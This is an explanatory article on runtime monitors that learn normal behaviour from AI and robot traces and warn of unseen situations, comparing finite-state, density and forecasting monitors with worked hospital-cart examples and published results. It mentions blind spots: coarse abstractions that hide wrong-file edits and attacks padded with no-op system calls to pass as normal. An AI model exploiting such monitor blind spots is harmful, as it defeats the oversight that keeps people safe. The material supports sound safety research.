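# Warning of unseen situations with models learned from an AI system's behavior traces

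## What is a model learned from traces, and what counts as an early warning?

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system while it runs and raising an alarm when its behavior departs from what its developers expect. One way to build a monitor is to record the system over many ordinary runs, fit a model to the recordings, and compare each new run with the model. Engineers then don't have to list in advance everything that could go wrong. But the recordings cover only what has already happened, and Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, argues that a deployed robot will eventually meet situations that cause it to make errors, however large and varied its training data.

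A hospital cart that delivers medicines and linen is an example of an agent, a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. A state is the situation at one moment, here the cart's position, speed and load, and what is in front of it. An action leads from one state to the next, and this step is called a transition. A trace is the time-ordered record of what the cart observed, what it did and what followed during one run. The hospital has logged 200 runs of 20 steps each, or 4,000 transitions, all on level floors. The cart has never used the ramp that leads down to the old wing.

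A behavioral model is fitted to such traces and separates normal states, transitions or sequences from the rest. Monitors built on behavioral models have three main designs. A finite-state monitor assigns every situation to one of a limited number of abstract states and raises an alarm when a state, or a transition between states, does not appear in the recorded traces. A density monitor scores how probable an observation or a whole trace is under the recorded data and raises an alarm when the score is low. A world-model monitor predicts the next observation from the history and the action, and raises an alarm when surprise, the gap between the prediction and what happened, is large.

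Software agents can be modeled the same way. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) treats a run of a language-model agent as a list of messages and maps each message to a symbol such as "search" or "edit". The mapping needed only 6 to 42 symbols across twelve public datasets. But if a tool call is reduced to the name of the tool, an edit to the right file and an edit to the wrong one get the same symbol, so a monitor that uses only the symbols can't tell them apart.

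The 200 runs are a sample from a process made up of the cart, the building, the staff and the day's orders. That process could have produced other runs, and the probabilities of all the possible runs form its distribution. An observation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely to have come from that process. But Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the term has no agreed precise definition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) add in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that only the training data themselves are unambiguously inside the training distribution.

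A situation can also be missing from the log simply because it is rare. Suppose the hospital's routine does send the cart over the ramp, but only once in a thousand runs. Then a log of 200 runs has about an 82% chance of containing no ramp. If it contains none, the ramp is an unseen region, meaning that the traces do not cover it, even though the process that generated them would eventually have produced it. Statisticians call the total probability of everything that has not yet appeared the missing mass. Sinha and colleagues point out that learned models can fail on such rare inputs even when nothing in the world has shifted.

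### Kinds of novelty

On the ramp the cart is in a new state, because its tilt sensor gives readings that aren't in the log. A new transition is harder to notice. The cart passes through the pharmacy lobby on most runs and the kitchen corridor on most runs, but it never goes straight from one to the other because a fire door between them is normally shut. When somebody props the door open, the cart can make that transition, which isn't in the log even though both places are.

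New combinations of familiar parts are far more numerous. The cart has carried full loads and crossed wet floors, but never both at once, and checking load and floor separately won't reveal anything unusual. A log of this size can't cover every combination. Even twelve yes-or-no features make 4,096 combinations, and the log has only 4,000 transitions, many of them repeats.

A situation can also look familiar when its dynamics have changed. For example, after the cart's brake wears down, the corridor, speed, load and command may all match the log, but the cart rolls half a meter further before it stops. *NovelGym* (2024), which describes a test environment for agents in open worlds, formally states this condition as a case where, for some state s and action a, the old outcome τ(s, a) differs from the new outcome τ′(s, a). A monitor can't detect the change from s alone, so it has to look at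 what follows the action. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) observe in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that an agent may not encounter such a change immediately, and that when outcomes are already uncertain, the change may become apparent only after several actions.

Researchers who study agents trained by trial and error usually use different categories. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) separates sensory anomalies, which change only what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change the world's dynamics. A smudge on the cart's camera is sensory, and the worn brake is semantic. The ramp is neither, because the building, the cart and its sensors have not changed.

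That oddity arises because "novel" has two meanings. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced, so that different agents can be tested on the same change. A ramp as old as the hospital is not novel by this definition. The closest match in the paper's scheme would be a change in the set of scenarios that occur, such as a new delivery address in the old wing. For a monitor fitted to traces, however, a situation can only be novel relative to those traces, and therefore to the sensors that recorded them. *NovelGym* gives the example of a mirrored floor plan, which is novel to an agent that assumes a fixed layout but may not be to one that steers by laser scanner.

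### Early for what?

One morning the usual route is blocked and the cart takes the ramp with a full load. At step 12 its wheels roll onto the slope and it enters the unseen region. At step 13 the monitor raises an alarm. The first unsafe act comes at step 15, when the policy releases the brake to regain its usual corridor speed. The loaded cart is soon going too fast for the brake to stop it, and at step 17 it hits a porter at the foot of the ramp.

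The alarm came one step after entry, two steps before the unsafe act and four steps before the harm, so it could be called early or late depending on the event one counts from. An alarm by step 11 would have been early in the strictest sense, before entry, while the cart was still on a floor that the log covers and could take another route. An alarm between steps 12 and 14 leaves time to hold the brake on the slope. An alarm at step 15 or 16 leaves time to sound a horn but little else. The time from an alarm to a later event is the alarm's lead time, which is meaningful only if the event is named.

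We keep the unsafe act separate from the harm because the act leads to harm only under some conditions. The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that come from a function's own shortcomings. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) interprets the standard's diagrams to mean that a hazardous event requires both a hazard and a scenario with conditions in which the hazard can lead to harm. A runaway cart on an empty ramp is still a hazard, but counting only collisions would miss it.

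Researchers use "early" in all of these senses. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) forecast the risk of a robot's proposed action before the robot carries it out, so they aim to warn before the unsafe act. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) warns of a coming task failure when consecutive OOD observations coincide with persistently uncertain actions. Because it needs unfamiliar observations, it can warn before the failure but not before the robot enters the unfamiliar situation. Cho and colleagues report stopping a coding agent's failing runs well before completion, so they measure earliness relative to the end of the run, not to any unsafe step.

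Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built a benchmark around the time between entry and failure. They ran trained controllers in seven simulated environments and at a random moment switched to an altered version, with noisy sensors, wind or different gravity. They avoided changes that would make the controller crash soon afterwards, because a crash is trivial to detect and an early one leaves no time to test a warning. Their monitors forecast an observation some number of steps ahead and compare it with the actual one, so the delay is at least that many steps. With a horizon of five steps, the cart's alarm would come at step 17 at the earliest, the same step as the collision.

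Some failures have no first unsafe act. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines language-model agents that miss their goal without any error message. Most of these failures are omissions, in which the agent stops while the goal is still within reach. Replaying every failing run from every point found a verifiable decisive step in 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), so the other 530 have no verified mistake from which to measure a warning's lead time.

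### New is not the same as dangerous

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The cart follows a level corridor to a ward. | The cart clips the door frame of a ward it visits daily, as it has done now and then in the log. |
| Unfamiliar | The cart takes the ramp with a light load and arrives without trouble. | The cart takes the ramp with a full load and runs away. |

A monitor fitted to traces sorts situations by whether they are familiar or new (the rows), but the hospital cares whether the system handles them safely (the columns). The light load on the ramp is an example of benign novelty, a new situation that the system handles safely, which shows up as a false alarm. The clipped door frame is a familiar failure, which shows up as a miss.

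Guérin and colleagues show both for image classifiers. When they doubled the brightness of test photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. A flawless OOD detector would throw out four correct answers for every wrong one if the brightened photographs count as OOD, and would let every error through if they don't. The researchers conclude that monitors should be graded on whether they catch the system's errors, and that excellent scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs can make a system seem safer than it is. This seems right for any system whose errors can be labelled afterwards, but it helps less before deployment, when the errors that matter have not happened yet.

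Whether a novelty is dangerous also depends on the agent's policy. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes dissimilarity, which is how far a world departs from past experience, from regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. Its example is CartPole, a simulation in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Reasonable changes to gravity did not hurt a near-optimal agent that simulated one step ahead, even though it still assumed the old value. Danesh and Fern also changed gravity in CartPole, from 9.8 to values between 9 and 11, and the average reward of their learned policy fell from 500 to about 405. The same sort of change harmed only one of the two controllers, though the set-ups also differed in other ways.

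*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes a similar grid from ISO 21448, which classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. In the standard, "known" means that engineers have identified the scenario, which is not quite the same as a log covering it. The size of each area in the grid represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, which depends on how likely they are and how bad the result would be. The same distinction applies here, since a hundred new posters in the corridors matter less than one ramp.

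### What the builders may use

A warning drawn from normal traces alone is a greater feat than one from a monitor whose builders had a file of ramp accidents. Any fair comparison of monitors has to state what information went in. From least to most, the builders may have:

- normal traces only;
- traces with a label, success or failure;
- a definition of unsafe states that an expert wrote, such as "faster than walking pace on a slope";
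- access to the system itself or a simulator, where they can try the ramp and see.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* belongs at the first level. It uses successful runs both to fit its monitor and to set the alarm threshold. Someone still had to judge which runs succeeded, and the hospital's 200 "normal" runs include the ones in which the door was clipped. Setting a threshold can also bring in outside knowledge. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning one by hand requires at least an implicit idea of the anomalies to come. Conformal calibration is one way to avoid this, because it sets the threshold from held-out normal runs.

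Liu and colleagues are at the second level, with a detector trained on successful and failed runs. Cho and colleagues fall between the first and second levels: they learn their behavioral model from successes and failures mixed together, then use the labels to predict failure. They also mention two tools from the third level, AgentSpec and ShieldAgent, which enforce safety policies that people defined beforehand. An expert rule can cover situations that appear in no trace, but the foresight is then partly the expert's, because whoever wrote the rule about slopes had already thought of slopes.

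The scale covers only what a monitor is given, not what people use to test it. Danesh and Fern needed simulators to create their altered worlds, and the replays that located the 66 decisive steps needed a repeatable environment, but the monitors in both cases worked without these tools.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The cart's wait for the lift varies from run to run, and a longer log will not reduce that variation. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines as randomness in the process that generates the data, irreducible within the chosen model. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the ramp, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data is usually thought to reduce it. Ideally, a monitor for unseen situations would respond to epistemic uncertainty and ignore variation in the lift wait.

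*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Its construction can be applied to the cart. Suppose the brake is equally likely to hold or fail on a slope, and runs on level floors come out the same either way. Then a million more level runs leave the uncertainty about the ramp at exactly one bit. If there is no noise, a single run on the ramp removes it. If a small fraction η of runs use the ramp, the number of runs needed grows as 1/η.

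Engineers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. Young shows that this disagreement can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty does not change, and that under a different training regime it reflects little more than the random numbers each model started from. So the models' predictions about the ramp can match even when the true uncertainty is high.

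### Scoring a monitor

Suppose the hospital tests a monitor on 1,010 further runs, ten of which go down the ramp with a full load. The true-positive rate is the share of dangerous runs that set off an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe runs that do. If these rates are 90% and 5%, the hospital gets 59 alarms, of which nine are real. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the share of safe runs that set off no alarm, is 92.5%. People use this measure because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

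All these figures depend on the alarm threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUPRC averages precision, the share of alarms that are real, across thresholds, and it changes with how common danger is. Guesswork would give an AUPRC of about 0.01 here. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUPRC is not in general the better measure for rare events, although many researchers hold that it is. AUROC weights all false positives equally, while AUPRC puts more weight on those with high scores, which suits a user for whom false alarms are a serious problem. Where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it would on the ramp, dangerous runs with low scores matter most, however rare danger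 is.

Neither area measures how quickly an alarm comes. Detection delay is the time from the entry or change to the alarm, which is one step for the cart. Agia counts an alarm at any point in a failing run as a true positive, so an alarm at step 20 counts the same as one at step 12, and reports detection time separately. It also matters whether a rate counts runs or steps. Agia counts runs, whereas Danesh and Fern compute AUROC over the individual time points of each run. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 1% per step over 20 steps interrupts about 18% of the cart's safe deliveries.

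## How does a monitor built on a finite set of states notice something new?

An engineer building a finite-state monitor for the hospital cart first defines the state abstraction, the rule that assigns each logged moment to an abstract state. In predicate abstraction, the rule is a list of yes-or-no questions called predicates. Is the cart loaded? Is it moving faster than half a meter per second? Is anyone within two meters? These three predicates have 2³ = 8 possible combinations of answers, and each combination is an abstract state.

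Choosing good predicates requires knowledge of the system, so some researchers let an algorithm group similar readings instead. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues did this in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2023) for simulated control problems such as landing a spacecraft, where the state is a list of continuous numbers. Their method can first shorten the list, keeping the dimensions that best predict the agent's next action. It then divides the readings into clusters, for example with k-means, which puts each reading in the cluster whose center is nearest.

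The engineer then rewrites every trace as a sequence of abstract states and counts the transitions. If the cart left state A 100 times and went to state B 80 times, the estimated probability of going from A to B is 80%. The states and these probabilities make up a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If the engineer records only which transitions occurred, the result is an automaton, which either accepts or rejects a run.

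### Origins in computer security

Security researchers built monitors of this kind in the 1990s. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded ordinary programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open or read a file. For each call, they noted which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. In their worked example, a new sequence differs from the normal eight-call sequence only in the fourth call. As a result, 4 of the 18 pairs of calls that the monitor checks (22%) don't match the recorded ones.

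For the mail program sendmail, 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 database entries. The researchers estimated that the database covered about one in two million of the possible patterns. A monitor like this depends on normal use producing few of the possible patterns, because if it produced all of them, nothing could count as an anomaly.

Normal behavior also differed between sites. *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, a later review by Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008), reports that only 29% of the call sequences of a printing program at MIT also appeared in the profile of the same program at the University of New Mexico. A monitor fitted at one site would therefore raise false alarms at the other. Many of the anomalies that Forrest and her colleagues detected were failed print jobs or faulty settings, not attacks. Other researchers showed that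 an attacker could pad an attack with calls that have no effect, so that the whole sequence looked normal.

### Prefix trees and merging

Unlike the 1996 database, which covered only the next few calls, a prefix tree stores whole runs. Suppose a coding agent receives a user's request, searches the code, edits a file, searches again and executes the program. The tree stores this run as a chain of five nodes: user, search, edit, search, execute. If the next run is user, search, edit, execute, it shares the first three nodes and then branches off.

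A prefix tree accepts only runs, or beginnings of runs, that it already contains, so nearly every fresh run would set off an alarm. To make the model generalize, the engineer merges nodes. Cho and colleagues merge all nodes that the same symbol leads into. In their example, the five-step run above, the two search nodes become one state, which can lead to either edit or execute. The merged automaton accepts the run user, search, execute, in which the agent runs the program without editing anything. No trace contains that run, though each of its steps occurs in some trace. What counts as new therefore depends largely on the merging rule.

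Merging still leaves some constraints in place. On the datasets that Cho and colleagues tested, the merged automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled versions of real sequences. These are easy cases, though, since a real novelty usually keeps most of the normal order. The method also drops any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless its state has no other way out. A harmless transition dropped this way will look new if it happens again.

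A more careful rule merges two nodes only if what follows them is similar. Tappler and colleagues use IoAlergia, which runs statistical tests on what follows each node and merges the pair if it finds no significant difference. Given many runs like the five-step one, IoAlergia would keep the two searches separate, because one leads to an edit and the other to execution. Executing straight after the first search would then be a new transition. With only a few runs, the tests can't detect the difference, so IoAlergia merges the nodes. The model is therefore most permissive where it has the least data, although a novelty detector should be stricter there.

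*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies a related algorithm, Alergia, to a language-model agent that tries to break into test computers. The agent's commands and the computers' replies are too varied to use as symbols, so the language model that runs the agent also proposes categories for them, merges near-synonyms and labels each step. *ATLAS* uses the learned models to explain the agent's strategy and to pass it on to smaller models. A monitor built this way could miss a new kind of command, because the language model might give it the nearest existing label.

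### Three alarms

A monitor can raise an alarm for an unknown state, an unknown transition or an improbable path. An unknown state is one with no logged visits. If the cart's states record both load and floor, the first full load on a wet floor is an unknown state, even though each condition has been logged before. Some abstractions can't produce this alarm by themselves. K-means assigns every reading to the nearest cluster, so the tilt reading from the ramp is assigned to a known state unless the engineer also sets a maximum distance.

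An unknown transition joins two known states, as when the cart goes through the propped-open fire door. An improbable path consists of steps that all occur in the log but rarely follow one another, and only a model with probabilities can detect it. Suppose the cart turns back on 5% of its visits to a doorway. One such turn means little, but four in a row have a probability of 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million, and may mean that the cart is stuck between two obstacles.

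The alarms also differ in how early they can come. The monitor can look up a state or transition only after it occurs, so on the ramp the unknown-state and unknown-transition alarms cannot come before step 12, when the wheels are already on the slope. An improbable-path alarm could come sooner, but only if the cart reached the ramp by an unusual series of known steps.

### How coarse should the states be?

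Suppose the cart's states record the kind of place (corridor, doorway, lift or ward), whether the cart is slow or fast, and whether it is loaded. That makes 16 states, and the log's 4,000 steps include an average of 250 visits to each. The ramp counts as a corridor, so when the loaded cart rolls onto it slowly, it is in a state that appears many times in the log. When the cart speeds up, it enters another familiar state, so the monitor raises no alarm before the cart hits the porter.

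Finer states have the opposite problem of raising too many alarms. Suppose the engineer divides 500 meters of corridor into 10-centimeter cells and adds ten speed bands and two loads. That makes 100,000 states, and 4,000 steps can visit at most about 4% of them. An ordinary delivery then keeps entering states with no earlier visits, so the alarm for the ramp is hard to pick out among dozens of others.

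Perhaps no intermediate resolution works. Adding a single predicate, "is the cart tilted?", would separate the ramp from everything else and only double the number of states. But, as with an expert rule, someone would have to anticipate slopes in order to add it.

### How smoothing hides novelty

Counting has a further difficulty, which is that a transition missing from the log gets a probability of zero. If the model is meant to forecast, this is a mistake, because the transition may only be rare. The standard remedy is to add a small constant to every count. The estimated probability of going from state i to state j becomes

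P(j | i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i α),

where n_ij is the number of logged transitions from i to j, n_i is the number of logged departures from i, k_i is the number of permitted next states, and α is the added count, usually 1.

Suppose the log shows the cart leaving a doorway 150 times, and the doorway has four permitted successors, one of which the cart has never used. That successor gets an estimated probability of (0 + 1) / (150 + 4) = 1/154, or about 0.65%. A successor that the cart has used once gets 2/154, or about 1.3%, so the difference between never and once shrinks to a factor of two.

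A probability of 0.65% doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, and no single threshold would reliably separate new exits from familiar ones. At a busier doorway with 1,500 logged exits, an exit that the cart has used five times gets 6/1,504, or about 0.4%, which is lower than the new exit's 0.65%. At a quiet doorway with five logged exits, a never-used exit gets 1/9, or 11%. An alarm for improbable paths has the same problem, because two steps of 5% each have a combined probability of 0.25%, which is also lower than 0.65%.

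An easy solution is to use the smoothed probabilities for forecasting and keep the raw counts to detect novelty. A transition with a raw count of zero is unknown, whatever its smoothed probability.

### Forecasting unsafe states

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain to forecast danger. Domain experts first define the unsafe states. In one example, a household agent must not stay out of the kitchen too long with the stove on. This rule needs three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The method maps traces to combinations of predicate values and counts the transitions between them. It smooths the counts by adding 1, but only for transitions that the experts consider possible.

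During a run, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from its current one. Suppose the stove is on and the agent has just left. In 70% of logged steps from this state the agent comes back and finishes safely, in 20% it stays away, and in 10% time runs out, which is unsafe. An agent that stays away faces the same odds again, so the probability r of ending up unsafe satisfies r = 0.1 + 0.2r. This gives r = 0.125, so the probability of staying safe is 0.875. If the threshold θ is 0.9, the monitor intervenes because 0.875 is below it, even though nothing unsafe has happened yet.

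Wang and colleagues tested the method on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator. Traffic rules often have deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, so the researchers added a countdown to the state and defined its expiry as unsafe. They learned a chain from 30 traces per scenario, and the monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. The table gives the average warning time in seconds, and its last row gives the false-alarm rate on safe runs.

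| Scenario and rule | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
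| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, is of little use because every safe run also sets off an alarm at that threshold. The results at θ = 0.3 are a more reliable guide, since the monitor raised no false alarms there on safe runs from six scenarios. It warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead at this threshold, but less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it only every half second to a second, so some of the shortest warnings would come too late to use.

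They also compare ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close speeds, distances and other signals are to breaking a rule. At its lowest threshold, REDriver gave no warning in three scenarios. But at its strictest threshold, it warned earlier than ProbGuard at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. It is hard to say which is better without a false-alarm rate for REDriver.

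The household tests used an agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o mini and carries out simulated chores. When the risk is too high, the monitor either halts the agent or re-prompts it by adding a note to its instructions with the rule at stake, the current state and the predicted risk.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
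| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at θ = 0.9 avoids about 38 unsafe outcomes per 100 tasks but prevents the completion of about 49 tasks. Re-prompting at the same threshold avoids about 27 unsafe outcomes and prevents the completion of about 12 tasks. Re-prompting seems better for chores, though perhaps not where a single unsafe outcome would be a disaster. It also depends on the agent acting on the note, because the monitor never overrides the agent.

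These are real forecasts, and they come before the unsafe act. But what they forecast is a state that an expert has already defined as unsafe, and the method has no alarm for a state or transition that is merely new. In the household tests, smoothing gives an unseen transition a small probability and the forecast carries on through it. In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues had to drop smoothing. The car stays in the same abstract state from one moment to the next more than 99.9% of the time, and under those conditions the guarantee that comes with smoothing would need an impractical number of traces. With plain frequencies, a way of crashing that appears in no trace adds nothing to the predicted risk. (Thirty traces are also too few for the weaker guarantee that remains, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.)

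Such a monitor could learn from the hospital cart's logged near misses that a fast cart close to a porter is likely to hit somebody. It could warn of the collision at the foot of the ramp once the cart was moving fast near the porter, if there was still time to brake, but it couldn't warn that the cart was about to enter a ramp.

### What to do with an unseen state

An older monitor, *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023), has an explicit rule for unseen states. It monitors agents trained by trial and error, and builds its states from the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's estimates of the total future reward from each available action. It divides every Q-value by a constant d and rounds up. Two situations with the same rounded values for all actions share an abstract state, so a larger d gives coarser states.

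The researchers ran each agent thousands of times and labeled every episode safe or unsafe. They then trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict the label from the abstract states that have appeared so far. In CartPole, an episode was unsafe if the cart strayed too far from the center of its track. In Mountain-Car, where a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, it was unsafe to cross the left edge. In a highway simulation it was unsafe to collide. Each test had 1,000 new episodes:

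| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average steps left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 |

The monitor did very well in the two simple tasks. On the highway it missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false.

The resolution problem also shows up in these experiments. In CartPole, the best setting of d turned 424,962 distinct situations into 1,659 abstract states, and on the highway the best setting turned 115,730 into only 136. Accuracy fell when the states were much coarser, because they no longer separated safe episodes from unsafe ones, and when they were much finer, because the forest had too many features to learn from. Finding the best setting relied on testing against labeled violations, which aren't available for violations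 nobody has seen yet.

When the agent reaches an abstract state that is missing from the training data, Zolfagharian and colleagues say the monitor can either stop the agent, in case the state is dangerous, or ignore the state and base its prediction on the others. They chose to ignore it, because their episodes contained only a few unseen states and the predictions were still correct. That is reasonable when test and training episodes come from the same agent in the same simulator, as they did here. But in a changed environment, ignoring unseen states would discard the only direct evidence of the change.

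States built from Q-values may also fail to reflect a change. If the cart's policy treated the ramp as more corridor, it would assign the usual Q-values to its actions there. The abstract state would then be a familiar one, and the monitor, like the policy, would not distinguish the ramp from the corridor.

### Wider estimates where data are thin

Smoothing gives a single estimate of each probability and doesn't show how much data supports it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces that estimate with an interval. It uses hidden Markov models, in which the monitor receives only noisy readings and has to infer the system's state from them. Each transition probability starts with an interval from almost 0 to almost 1, which narrows as samples come in. The monitor's risk estimate is the highest risk under any model that fits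 within the intervals.

The doorway example shows how this differs from smoothing. Suppose each interval starts at 1% to 99% and counts as much as ten observations. After 150 exits, none of them to the fourth successor, the worst-case probability of that exit is about 6%. After only five exits it is about 65%, whereas smoothing gave 11%. If that exit led to a dangerous state, the interval monitor would report a high risk after five exits and a low risk after 150.

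A high worst-case risk can come from known danger or from a lack of data. The width of the interval between the lowest and highest possible risks distinguishes the two, because the interval is wide only where data are thin. Skurka and colleagues use this width to decide where to collect more samples, which requires a simulator that can start from chosen states. The width could serve equally well as a novelty signal that responds to epistemic uncertainty.

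The tests included a plane landing while vehicles cross the runway, one robot tracking another, and the board game snakes and ladders. The researchers compared each monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities but receives the same noisy readings. In one of the robot tests, monitors with single-number probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the interval monitors almost never did. In another test, which had regions that samples rarely reach, the single-number monitors sometimes rated high-risk traces as low-risk, and the interval monitors overestimated the risk.

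The intervals only cover uncertainty about the probabilities, however. The method assumes that somebody has already listed the states and the possible transitions between them. If a cart's state list has no entry for slopes, the monitor would treat the ramp as part of the corridor state and apply that state's narrow intervals to it. When the researchers withheld some of the variables in snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some traces. Size is also a limit, since every method they tried on a landing problem with 10,760 states was far from the ideal monitor, and a version with 21,520 states didn't finish within twelve hours.

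### Learning the abstraction from the traces

One way to choose the states is to derive them from the traces. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents that use tools. Developers choose which variables to record, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. An algorithm then builds a decision tree of predicates over these variables, and each leaf of the tree is an abstract state.

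The algorithm picks predicates by information gain, which here measures how much the answer to a question reduces uncertainty about the agent's next action. If B is the set of logged situations at a node, a predicate π splits it into B₁ (yes) and B₀ (no), and

gain(π) = H(B) − (|B₁|/|B|) H(B₁) − (|B₀|/|B|) H(B₀),

where H is the entropy of the next action, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A question that separates situations in which the agent reads a file from those in which it writes one has a high gain.

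Suppose the cart's log includes the tilt sensor, which read zero on every run. The answer to "is the cart tilted?" is always no, so B₀ is all of B, B₁ is empty and the gain is zero. The algorithm will never choose this question, because it only picks distinctions that mattered in the past. It leaves out any variable that has never changed, even if the first change in that variable is what makes a situation new. A tree also sends every situation to some leaf, so the monitor can never raise an unknown-state alarm.

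The other two alarms respond to unseen transitions and improbable paths. Koohestani and colleagues don't smooth their counts, because they want the model to reflect only observed behavior, so an unseen transition has a probability of zero and stands out immediately. For improbable paths, the monitor adds up the logarithms of the transition probabilities. This sum falls with every step, so a long run would always look suspicious next to a short one. To avoid this, the monitor compares runs at fixed checkpoints, for instance after 10, 20 and 30 steps, and warns if the current run's sum is well below the average of past runs at the same point.

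Koohestani and colleagues tested a prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 normal traces and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extreme lengths or an odd balance of reads and writes. The prototype detected both kinds of anomaly but also raised many false alarms about the balance. They suspect that some of the abstract states lump together behavior that should be separate. They plan to split such states automatically whenever the model predicts something the traces don't support, but they haven't built this step yet. It might well reduce the false alarms, but it would choose its new questions by information gain from the same log, so the cart's monitor still wouldn't check for tilt.

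## How does a density model score unfamiliarity, and when does the score mislead?

A density monitor for the hospital cart fits a probability density to the logged readings, without needing a list of states. It scores each new situation on a continuous scale, so a steep tilt can score worse than a slight one. A density is probability per unit of whatever the sensors measure. If the cart's speed has a density of 1.5 per m/s around 1 m/s, then about 1.5% of the speed readings fall in a band 0.01 m/s wide around that speed. An input's likelihood is the density that the fitted model gives it. Monitors usually use the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is high for unfamiliar inputs.

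### What the model covers

Suppose the cart is in an ordinary corridor with a porter ahead, as in hundreds of logged steps, and its policy outputs a full-speed command. A density model over single observations gives this observation a normal score because the scene is familiar. The score can change only after the cart has sped up. A model of actions given observations, p(a | o), would assign the command a low density before the motors respond.

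A model of whole traces covers both, because the log-likelihood of a trace has two parts at each step:

log p(trace) = Σ_t [log p(o_t | history) + log p(a_t | o_t, history)].

The first part is low after an unusual observation, and the second is low after an unusual action. Long histories are hard to model from 200 runs, so engineers often use a short window. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give their monitor for robot arms only the two latest observations, to avoid overfitting to past runs. Some of the scores they compare also use the robot's planned actions, but their density scores don't. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* argues that monitors using only observations can miss early signs of trouble in the actions.

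*Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) scores whole trajectories for a robot hand with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. The model generates several trajectories from the hand's current state, and the monitor measures how well the model restores each one after noise has corrupted it. If the average restoration is poor, the model probably cannot generate a useful continuation from that state, and the hand switches to a recovery behavior.

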